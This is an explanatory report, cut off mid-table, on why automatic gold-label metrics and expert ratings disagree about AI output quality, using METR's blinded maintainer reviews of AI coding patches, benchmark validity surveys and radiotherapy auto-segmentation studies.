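# When automatic metrics and expert ratings disagree about the quality of AI output

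## What gold-label metrics measure and what experts judge

Developers and buyers of AI systems usually compare them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each system's outputs. The rule usually relies on a gold label, which is an answer, reference text, expert outline or test set prepared in advance. A gold-label metric is an automatic score of how closely a system's outputs match the gold labels. It costs little to run, and anyone who runs it on the same outputs gets the same number. An expert rating is a judgement of those outputs by someone qualified to do or use that kind of work. Metrics and expert ratings often rank systems in the same order. When they don't, anyone choosing a system needs to know what the metric measures and what the experts judge.

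### Gold labels and the scores computed from them

Most gold labels begin with somebody's judgement. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators independently classify 500 test questions by the kind of knowledge each required: cultural, regional, dialect or none of these. The majority vote became the label, but on 23 questions the annotators gave three different answers, so those questions had no label. The same set of answers from a language model scored 83.9% against the labels with those 23 questions left out and 80.0% with them counted as errors.

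In translation, the gold label is a whole text. For an annual comparison of translation systems, professional translators wrote the references without looking at machine output (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Some gold labels are wrong, but even a correct one usually records only one of several acceptable answers.

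The simplest metric is accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{outputs that match their gold label}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

Accuracy misleads when one answer is much more common than the others. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, used a language model to screen research articles for a review and checked it against human decisions on 50 of them. The model rightly included 8 articles, wrongly included 2, rightly excluded 39 and wrongly excluded 1. That is an accuracy of 47/50, or 94%. A program that excluded every article would still have scored 82%. The F1 score avoids this by combining precision (the share of the model's inclusions that were right) with recall (the share of relevant articles that it included):

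$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here precision is 8/10 and recall 8/9, so F1 is 84%. The program that excludes everything finds no relevant article and gets zero.

Longer texts almost never match a reference exactly, so metrics for them count overlap. BLEU, a long-established translation metric, uses the share $p_n$ of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, usually for $n$ from 1 to 4:

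$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor lowers the score when the output length $c$ is shorter than the reference length $r$. chrF, a metric related to BLEU, compares sequences of characters instead of words. Word overlap can miss errors in meaning. In an example from Lavie and colleagues, the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" has the reference "We don't speak Italian", and a faulty system produces "I don't speak Spanish!" Two of its four words are in the reference. The translation "Italian isn't a language we speak" is stiff but correct, and three of its six words are in the reference, so both outputs have a $p_1$ of 50%. The wrong translation also shares one of its three two-word sequences with the reference, while the correct one shares none.

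For computer code the gold label is a set of tests. Let $t_{ij}$ be 1 if the program written for task $i$ passes test $j$, and 0 if it fails. Over $N$ tasks, the strict version of the test pass rate is

$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j} t_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only when a program passes all its tests. A program that fails one test in ten therefore scores the same as one that doesn't run, and a program that passes every test gets full credit even if nobody else could maintain it.

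A gold-label metric can score a text lower after professional editors have corrected it. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) had professional editors fix the errors left by GECToR, an automatic grammar corrector. Against the official references of one standard test, the score fell from 64.9 to 51.6 on a variant of F1 that gives precision extra weight. Recall rose from 58 to 71 because the editors made more of the corrections listed in the references, but precision dropped from 67 to 48 because they also made changes that the references lacked. Vadehra and colleagues attribute the drop to paraphrasing and rewriting, which editors do differently from one another even when told to change as little as possible.

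### Expert ratings and usability

An expert can judge an output without a stored answer, so she can accept a wording that nobody anticipated, object to a defect that nobody thought to test for, and give serious mistakes more weight. The WMT campaign's rating rules also account for severity. Under one protocol, annotators mark each error in a translation, and each minor error takes 1 point off the score while each major one takes off 5. Under another, they mark the errors and then set a slider between 0% ("broken") and 100% ("perfect"), with "flawed" at 33% and "good" at 66%. Accuracy, by contrast, counts each output only as right or wrong. Expert ratings are also noisy, since experts differ with one another and sometimes with their own earlier ratings.

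People choosing a system mostly want experts to judge usability, meaning how far an output can serve its purpose as it stands. One way to measure this is to ask whether a client would accept the work. In the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI systems on freelance projects, evaluators compare each deliverable with the client's brief and a human professional's version, then decide whether it would be "accepted by a reasonable client". The result is easy to interpret, but it treats a near miss the same as a complete failure. A rating on a scale, like the WMT slider, records that difference, but nobody can say what ten points are worth in money or hours.

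Correction time can be put in those terms. Vadehra and colleagues distinguish technical effort (the number of edits), cognitive effort (working out what is wrong) and temporal effort, the total time, which includes both. They had eight professional editors correct 5,789 sentences in three versions each, one untouched and two already processed by grammar tools, and logged the time for every sentence. Where nobody has run a clock, researchers often fall back on counting edits with a measure called HTER:

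$$\text{HTER} = \frac{\text{edits from the output to its corrected version}}{\text{words in the corrected version}}$$

The number of edits depends on who corrects the translation. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared two groups correcting specialised translations. Specialists in language technology had an average HTER more than 10 points higher than that of translators, who tend to follow established guidelines for this kind of work.

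An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. A firm tries two systems on the same 100 items.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that match the gold label | 92 | 88 |
| Errors | 8 | 12 |
| Repair time per error | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total repair time | 240 minutes | 12 minutes |

System A scores four points higher than System B on accuracy, but its errors take twenty times as long to repair. They might be wrong premises that run through a whole document, while System B's might be misformatted dates. Repairing all of B's errors takes 12 minutes, so A's 8 errors would have to take less than a minute and a half each for A to be quicker to repair.

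Someone has to find the errors before repairing them. If checking takes two minutes per output, it adds 200 minutes for each system, and the totals become 440 minutes for A and 212 for B. B still takes less time, but by a factor of about two instead of twenty. Acceptance, however, could favour A, because a strict client who takes only flawless work would accept 92 of its outputs and 88 of B's. The three measures of usability can therefore favour different systems, and the right one depends on what happens to a faulty output in practice. Time is the natural measure if someone repairs the output, while acceptance is more suitable if it goes straight to a customer.

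### Agreement on outputs and agreement on systems

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human judgements of the same outputs, a procedure called meta-evaluation. They can measure item-level agreement (also called "segment-level" or "instance-level"), which is how consistently the metric gives high scores to the individual outputs that experts rate highly. They can also measure system-level agreement, which is how closely the ranking of whole systems by average metric score matches their ranking by average expert rating over many outputs.

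*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) explains why a metric that judges individual outputs well can still rank systems wrongly. Item-level agreement depends on how many mistakes the metric makes, whereas the ranking also depends on which systems' outputs it misjudges. Suppose experts accept 80 of 100 outputs from System C and 75 of 100 from System D. A metric agrees with them on 190 of the 200 outputs (95%), and its ten mistakes are all outputs from D that it accepted and the experts rejected. It therefore accepts 85 outputs from D and 80 from C, and ranks the systems in the wrong order.

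A metric can also misjudge many individual outputs and still rank the systems correctly. If another metric gets 30% of outputs wrong, at random and equally often for both systems, its expected scores are 62 for C and 60 for D. C still ranks first, but the gap has shrunk from five points to two, so it takes many more outputs to detect.

In the 2025 WMT comparison of translation metrics, those built on large language models were best at ranking systems, but some older reference-based metrics, including chrF, did best on single segments. Lavie and colleagues call the segment-level result surprising because specially trained metrics had led in recent years, and they can't fully explain it. The survey *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports that earlier studies usually found metrics more dependable for systems than for sentences. System-level agreement is needed to choose between two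 systems, but a metric that decides which outputs can skip human review needs item-level agreement, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the other.

### Construct validity and criterion validity

Psychologists met the same difficulty with tests of intelligence and personality. They use the word "validity" for the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, and most of them hold that validity is a property of the conclusion as much as of the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves mathematics olympiad problems. That result is reasonable evidence that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. In the repair example, the accuracy figures fully support the conclusion that A matches stored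 answers more often, but not the conclusion that A will save the firm work.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of the difference between criterion validity and construct validity. Criterion validity concerns whether a score predicts an outcome that matters. The investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome for the same people, and computes the correlation between the two. The task on the test doesn't have to matter in itself. An employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Construct validity concerns whether a score measures the quality it is named after, such as anxiety or mathematical reasoning. Investigators need to establish it when no single outcome is accepted as the full definition of that quality,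 and they have to rely on indirect evidence. The score should correlate with measures of related qualities but not with measures of unrelated ones.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this kind of check to 56 benchmarks, using the scores of 53 models. One of them, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong; the correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that merely reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that strong models tend to do well on everything and that the analysis does not remove this general factor, which weakens the comparison. The sample item still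 makes it plausible that BBQ partly measures reasoning.

Thellmann and colleagues came closer to testing criterion validity. They asked whether a machine-translated version of MMLU, a widely used English exam, predicts how models do on exams written in Nordic and Baltic languages. For tests that overlapped with the school and university curriculum, the correlation between the two rankings of 29 models reached 0.89, where 1 means identical order. For questions about Swedish people and events, the correlation was 0.51, and the translated exam added no significant predictive value beyond model size and language proficiency. Part of the gap may come from format, because only the Swedish fact test required open answers. The study also predicts results on other benchmarks, while a buyer would want predictions of accepted work or hours saved.

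Cronbach and Meehl warn that a criterion may be no more valid than the test it is meant to check, so expert ratings are not automatically the right standard for judging a metric. They describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which is hardly better evidence than the test. They also note that people first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their own sense of hot and cold, but thermometers proved to be more accurate than that sense. A disagreement between a metric and experts is therefore a reason to examine both.

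### How often benchmark authors check validity

The largest survey of current practice, by Bean and colleagues, started from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, the language-model screening described above reduced them to 522, and manual selection left 445 articles that each introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a fixed list of questions about the articles: what each benchmark claims to measure, which tasks and metric it uses, and what evidence supports the claim.

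Exact matching against a stored answer was by far the most common scoring method. It was used in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only method in 40.7%. Human ratings were used in 13.0% and were the only method in 1.8%. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to measure. An older review of 84 papers, cited in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), found a similar pattern. Technical performance was covered in 83% of the works, human-centred evaluation in 30%, and both in 15%.

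Some of these counts are less reliable than they look. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles and gave the same answer 68% of the time on average. They agreed only 54% of the time on whether an article defined the quality it measured, which is barely better than a coin toss, so the reported 78.2% of articles with a definition deserves little weight. Agreement was only somewhat higher on the question about evidence of validity.

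On criterion validity, the appendix shows that only 23 entries, about 5%, record an actual comparison between benchmark results and results from more realistic use. The main text reports that 31.2% of articles made such a comparison, but most of those entries are benchmarks that the reviewers judged to be realistic already. Reviewers agreed on this question 59% of the time, so the true figure could well be higher, though it would have to be several times higher for such comparisons to count as normal practice.

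## Having experts review outputs that the metric has passed

Few benchmark authors compare their scores with realistic use, but anyone with access to a few experts can do it. The experts, who must be qualified to use the outputs, review those that a gold-label metric has passed, and the researcher counts how many they would accept. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, applied this test to computer code on a small scale in its August 2025 *Research Update*. METR (2026) repeated it the following March with more models and stricter controls.

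Open-source software suits this kind of study because its developers already have a procedure for accepting work. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in an issue, and a developer writes a patch (a set of edits to the code) to resolve it. A maintainer, who is responsible for the project's code, then merges the patch or asks for changes. Both studies had AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, attempt issues that humans had already resolved. The tests that came with the human patches served as the standard for correctness. Reviewers then decided whether they would merge each AI patch as it stood.

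### Giving both judges the same outputs

For the August study, METR took 18 issues from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Human developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted the issues without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts (plus or minus 19 points) passed the tests. METR's staff then picked one attempt per issue at random. They left out three issues for lack of time, reviewed the other 15 patches by hand, and judged none ready to merge.

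The 38% and the zero are not directly comparable because they cover different attempts. Only 4 of the 15 reviewed patches had passed the tests, so the fair comparison is 4 against 0. If the metric and the experts score different outputs, the gap between their scores combines their disagreement with any difference in quality between the two sets, and the two effects cannot be separated afterwards.

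Four patches is also a very small sample. If maintainers would accept half of all patches that pass the tests, a reviewer would still reject all four one time in sixteen. The repair estimates are more informative than the fact that none of the four was acceptable. METR put the average repair at 26 minutes for the four patches that had passed, about a third of the time the human developers spent on the whole job. The average over all 15 was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 for the 11 that had failed. By these estimates, patches that passed the tests needed less repair, but even the quickest repair would have taken 15 minutes. METR calls the estimates very rough, since the reviewers had not written the original patches and worked by comparing the two versions.

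The patch that needed a 15-minute repair adds a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji and other characters made of several parts. It passed a thorough set of tests and worked just as the human version did. But the agent had ignored an existing function for counting such characters and added redundant checks on the input. The agent's documentation, formatting and tests also fell short of the project's standards.

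The March study covers many more outputs. METR used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 projects, and took existing attempts by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, which together account for 95 of the issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. For the main comparison, METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that had failed the tests. This saves a lot of expert time, but is only accurate if the tests never fail a good patch.

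### Hiding the source from reviewers

Reviewers who know that a machine wrote something may hold it to a different standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked code reviewers to rate how willing they would be to accept human-written and AI-written changes that had passed the project's automatic checks, without asking for further explanation. For all eight kinds of change, more respondents rated the AI version lower than rated it higher. The split was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 146 rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents were also more inclined to withhold approval from AI-written changes when they were unsure. Both surveys record what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do in an actual review.

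Extra caution about AI-written code may be sensible in daily work, because a human author can explain the code and maintain it later. It is a problem when testing a metric, because the metric scores only the output and the experts should do the same.

The August reviewers knew that an AI agent had written every patch. In March, METR included human patches and told the maintainers only that humans had written some of the patches they would see. Because several models had attempted each issue, METR also split the reviews into waves so that no issue appeared twice in the same wave. The maintainers were not measurably harsher or more lenient in later waves.

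The blinding was probably incomplete. As METR acknowledges, the human patches were already part of the projects, so a maintainer could have recognised one, and AI-written code often has a recognisable style. If maintainers were more lenient with patches they recognised as human, or stricter with those that looked machine-made, the study overstates the gap. Asking reviewers to guess the source after each decision is an easy way to check how well the blinding worked.

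### Using human work as a baseline

Experts also reject good work. To measure how often, METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. Without this figure, a reader would blame the AI systems for rejections that competent human work also receives.

METR adjusts for this by dividing the acceptance rate of AI patches by that of human patches:

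$$\text{normalised acceptance} = \frac{\text{share of AI patches accepted}}{\text{share of human patches accepted}}$$

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its normalised acceptance is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average over the five models, normalised acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. The standard error, which indicates how far chance could have moved that figure, was 2.7 points, so chance alone is a very unlikely explanation. Without normalisation the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. Let $T$ be the average test pass rate and $M$ the average share of patches that maintainers accepted, both in percent:

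$$T - M = 34.9 \qquad\qquad T - \frac{M}{0.68} = 24.2$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $M\,(1/0.68 - 1) = 10.7$, so $M$ is about 22.7 and $T$ about 57.6.

| | Pass the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 32 points |
| AI patches, unadjusted | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| AI patches, normalised | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

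Normalisation therefore removes 10.7 of the 34.9 points, almost a third of the gap. Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests (22.7/57.6), which is 58% of the rate at which they accepted human patches. METR says that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after normalisation, but the averages give a figure closer to 42%.

Dividing by the baseline assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they do accept some bad patches, the calculation overstates the share of passing AI patches that are fit to merge. For example, if they accepted one bad patch in ten, that share would be (39.4 − 10)/(68 − 10), or 51%, instead of 58%.

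The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's standard error leaves this out. A 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from about 54% to 80%, and the normalised gap would be about 16 points at the low end and 29 at the high end. The standard error of 2.7 therefore greatly understates the uncertainty about the gap's size. There is little doubt that a gap exists, though, because it would disappear only if maintainers accepted just 39% of good human patches, which is far below that interval.

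METR also tried counting a patch as accepted if the maintainers had estimated that it was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this more lenient criterion. Many of the rejected human patches were therefore close to acceptable, and the decision depended partly on the reviewer's taste. Under this criterion, the AI systems' normalised scores were still only about half of their test scores.

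The normalised gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so we can't separate the projects' standards from the maintainers' personal strictness. The gap varies too much between projects for 24 points to serve as a standard discount on test scores elsewhere.

### Recording the reasons for rejection

A buyer can't tell from an acceptance rate whether the rejected outputs were useless or merely untidy. In the August study, METR's reviewers checked every patch for five kinds of defect and recorded all the defects they found.

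| Defect | 4 patches that passed the tests | 11 patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

The tests were good at detecting a faulty core, which was their purpose. The reviewers found one in all 11 patches that had failed and in only one of the four that had passed. The other defects were about as common in both groups. With only four passing patches, each accounts for 25 percentage points, so the comparison could reveal only large differences, but it gives no sign that passing the tests is related to better documentation or formatting. All 15 patches had at least three of the five defects. Most of these defects are easy to fix individually, but a patch is ready only when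 all of them are fixed.

The March maintainers instead gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was too low. One reason per patch is quicker to record and easier to count, but fixing the main defect may leave others that nobody wrote down.

These reasons show differences between models that the test scores miss. Of the patches under review, 61 by GPT-5 had passed the tests, compared with 60 by Claude Opus 4 and 63 by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the three were nearly equal by that measure. But the maintainers' reasons showed that GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. They also help explain why Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was only slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although more of its patches passed the tests. Many patches had moved from failing the tests to failing only on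 code quality, an improvement that the acceptance rate doesn't reflect.

METR also expressed both kinds of result as a time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
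| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests, but by the maintainers' decisions it ties for last with a model released more than a year earlier. The exact order is not very reliable, because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks and the estimates are unstable. METR considers only the large overall drop well established. Still, GPT-5's lower rank fits the reasons the maintainers gave, and a buyer who looked only at pass rates would have had no warning of it.

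### Checking outputs that the metric failed

Reviewing only the outputs that passed can reveal where the metric is too lenient, but not where it is too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request (the form in which they submit a patch) to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that is equally good. If that happens often, the metric can understate how useful a system is, and counting all failed outputs as rejected hides the error.

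METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a wrongly failed patch on only one issue, or 3.7%. All 11 failed patches in the August study had a faulty core, which is consistent with this result. About 42% of AI patches in the March study failed the tests. If maintainers would have accepted 3.7% of those, the unadjusted acceptance rate would rise from 22.7% to about 24.3%, and the normalised gap would shrink from 24.2 points to about 22. METR made a similar correction and also found little change.

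One case in 27 is weak evidence of a low rate, though. It is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, which would make the normalised gap only about 12 points. The 31 patches were not a random sample, since they came from a pilot and a later check. SWE-bench Verified is also a favourable case, because people had already screened its tests for ones that would fail valid solutions. On a benchmark without such screening, the check should use a larger, random sample of failed outputs. The organisers can mix these with the passed outputs so that reviewers don't know which are which.

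When the gold label is a set of tests, researchers can also look for wrongly failed outputs by running code. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used language models to flag tasks whose tests seemed to require something the issue never mentioned, then loosened that requirement and rescored the failed patches. It kept a loosened test set only if the unrepaired code still failed and the human patch and all previously successful patches still passed. A patch that now passes may have been wrongly failed before, but weaker tests let more patches through whether or not the original tests were too strict. An expert therefore still has to review the patches that changed from fail to pass, which is much less work than reviewing all the failures.

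### Whether the gap is growing

A buyer comparing successive versions of a system may not see acceptance rise as fast as test scores. In the March study, normalised acceptance rose more slowly than the test pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). METR treats this result as only suggestive.

The difference depends heavily on which data are included. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best available model at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. It also varied by project. Acceptance improved more slowly for Sphinx and pytest (by 21.4 and 23.7 points a year) but faster for scikit-learn (by 12.1 points).

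Even if the difference is real, it doesn't mean that a test pass has become less trustworthy. METR's normalised and unadjusted figures together imply that the test pass rate rose by about 28 points a year and normalised acceptance by about 18. If normalised acceptance had stayed at 58% of the pass rate throughout, it would have risen by 0.58 × 28, or about 16 points a year, and the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year, slightly more than the reported widening. On these numbers, newer models' passing patches were, if anything, a little more likely to be acceptable than older models'.

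*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, goes further and argues that acceptance did not improve at all after early 2025. It fits several lines to the five acceptance rates, leaving out one model at a time and predicting its rate from the other four. A flat line had the smallest squared error (0.0100), ahead of a line with one step (0.0117) and a rising line (0.0129). This is a good reason not to read a trend into the data, but it doesn't establish that models had stopped improving. With only five points, leaving out one model can tilt a rising line enough to spoil its prediction, so the data can't distinguish a slow rise from none.

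### Limits of the studies and evidence on newer models

METR does not present the gap as a limit on what AI agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks that better instructions could prevent many of the complaints about code quality and project standards.

The review also differed from normal practice. Because the issues were old, METR had to restore each project to an earlier state, in which the automatic checks that usually run on a new patch no longer worked. The maintainers had to trust METR's statement that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. These conditions also applied to the human patches, so comparing the AI patches with that baseline corrects for part of their effect. METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI systems, because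 the August reviewers had found this defect in all four passing patches. The March tasks were much smaller too, with human patches that changed about 17 lines on average, against more than 500 in August. Both differences help explain why the August reviewers accepted no patches while the March maintainers accepted 39% of passing patches.

The newest model in either study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. No published study has repeated the blind maintainer review with models released in 2026, and METR's *Progress Report March – June 2026* lists no such repeat. The 24-point gap therefore can't be assumed to hold for current models, and it may have shrunk if developers have trained them to follow project standards.

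The closest evidence on 2026 models is in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers from Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users fell back on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of patches merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the 95% interval (−1.4 to 4.3) includes zero. Hua also found no increase from five ordinary model upgrades.

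The merges in Hua's data are a different kind of judgement, so they may not show the same disagreement between tests and usefulness. In a sample of 2,019 patches, 95% had been merged by the person who wrote them. Developers were also already merging 94.5% of their patches before they upgraded, which left a better model little room to raise the rate. Hua notes that the estimates are too small if the differences between models appear mainly when someone else reviews the work, which is the situation METR studied.

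Automatic measurements suggest that passing patches from newer models still contain unneeded edits that a maintainer could object to. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) analysed 6,728 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, from 18 models, some from 2026. In a check against the human patches, its measure flagged 3,753 of 14,591 pieces of code as containing unneeded edits, and 43% of the flagged pieces were outside the code that the human developers had changed. No maintainer judged how many of these edits would have stopped a merge.

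In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to build maintainers' judgement into a benchmark. They work at Cognition, which has its own coding agent. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote 150 tasks and listed the defects that would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any of these defects scores zero. One task asks for a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The program works correctly now, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the remaining lines will still go to the old place. Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

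FrontierCode's scores still don't replace a review, because maintainers write the criteria in advance and tests and language models then apply them to the patches. That makes FrontierCode a more demanding gold-label metric. Lu and colleagues report that it wrongly passes 81% fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro does. For an independent check, maintainers would need to judge the same patches that the benchmark has scored, without knowing their source, as METR had maintainers do in March.

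## Finding out what the metric missed

When expert ratings and a metric disagree about the same outputs, the researcher has to find out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. Weighting errors differently helps if the metric treats trivial and serious ones alike, but not if the reference answers are wrong. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where clinicians already check organ outlines and X-ray reports drafted by machines before using them.

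### Sorting outputs into four cells

The researcher first sets a cut-off for the metric and another for the expert rating. Each output then belongs in one of four cells.

| | Experts accept | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Metric high | Agreement | Metric too lenient or experts too strict |
| Metric low | Metric too strict or experts too lenient | Agreement |

Radiotherapy provides a real example. Before treatment, a clinician outlines the organs near the tumour on each slice of a scan, so that planners can calculate how much radiation each organ will receive. Software can now draw these outlines, and developers usually score them with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the software's outline $A$ and an expert's outline $B$:

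$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Here $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the two volumes and $|A \cap B|$ is the volume they share. Scores range from 0 for outlines with no overlap to 1 for identical outlines, and researchers commonly count 0.8 or more as good agreement.

Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, compared Dice with visual ratings for a commercial program. They chose 69 patients and deliberately included difficult anatomy. Two radiation oncologists and two medical physicists scored each outline from 1 to 5, and an outline failed if at least two of them judged that it needed complete redrawing. For the heart and the prostate, the published percentages are enough to fill in all four cells.

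| | Dice above 0.8, accepted | Dice above 0.8, rejected | Lower Dice, accepted | Lower Dice, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (35 patients) | 31 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Prostate (34 patients) | 14 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

All four rejected heart outlines came from patients with a collapsed lung, which distorts the anatomy around it. The study had only ten such patients, so reviewers rejected 40% of their heart outlines, although every one had a Dice above 0.8. Reviewers also rejected 11 of 35 aorta outlines. Only five of the 35 had a low Dice, so at least six of the rejected outlines had scored well.

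The 20 low-scoring prostates have a different explanation. Small organs tend to get low Dice values because an error of a given width takes up a larger share of their volume. The reviewers were also lenient, passing any outline that was a usable starting point for corrections. Tozuka and colleagues say the prostate outlines would still need slice-by-slice editing because the prostate is the treatment target. Tozuka and one co-author hold stock in the company that makes the program.

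No single cut-off would remove both kinds of disagreement. A lower one would admit the prostates but still accept the four hearts, and a higher one might exclude the hearts but would reject even more prostates that the experts accepted. In other cases, a small change in the cut-off removes one kind of disagreement. The metric and the experts then differ only in strictness, and the researcher can adopt the new cut-off.

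Disagreements that remain usually have one of four causes. The cell narrows down the cause, and the experts' written reasons usually identify it.

| Cause | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gold label leaves out a quality that users need | Experts reject high-scoring outputs for a defect that cost no points | Measure the missing quality separately |
| The metric weights all errors alike | Experts reject high-scoring outputs for a defect that cost few points | Weight errors by their consequences |
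| The gold label is wrong or is one of several right answers | Experts accept low-scoring outputs, and several systems may give the same "wrong" answer | Correct the label or add alternatives |
| The experts are wrong | The reason they give doesn't hold up when someone checks it | Have someone else review the evidence |

### Qualities that the gold label leaves out

METR's maintainers rejected many patches for poor code quality, which the tests didn't measure. For organ outlines, the metric often misses the time a clinician needs to correct them. Some of the oesophagus outlines in the study by Tozuka and colleagues stopped several slices too early. They overlapped poorly with the expert outlines, but the reviewers accepted them because a clinician only had to add the missing slices. An outline with a jagged edge can have a high Dice score and still need correction on every slice.

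Delopoulos, Marschner and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and clinical evaluation of an in-house thoracic auto-segmentation model*, timed such corrections with a stopwatch. Physicians corrected automatic outlines of nine organs for 11 lung cancer patients and drew the outlines by hand for another 11. The software halved the median total time, from 25 minutes to 12.5. The researchers also calculated the Dice score between each automatic outline and its corrected version, and correlated it with the correction time. A negative correlation is the desirable result, because it means that outlines with more overlap took less time to correct.

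| Organ | Median Dice | Median time to correct | Median time by hand | Correlation of Dice with correction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | 0.99 | 28 s | 384 s | −0.43 |
| Heart | 0.97 | 56 s | 119 s | −0.15 |
| Aorta | 0.94 | 92 s | 116 s | −0.76 |
| Trachea | 0.88 | 87 s | 72 s | −0.32 |
| Spinal canal | 0.87 | 36 s | 64 s | −0.58 |
| Oesophagus | 0.85 | 161 s | 146 s | −0.82 |
| Left bronchial tree | 0.82 | 86 s | 70 s | +0.60 |

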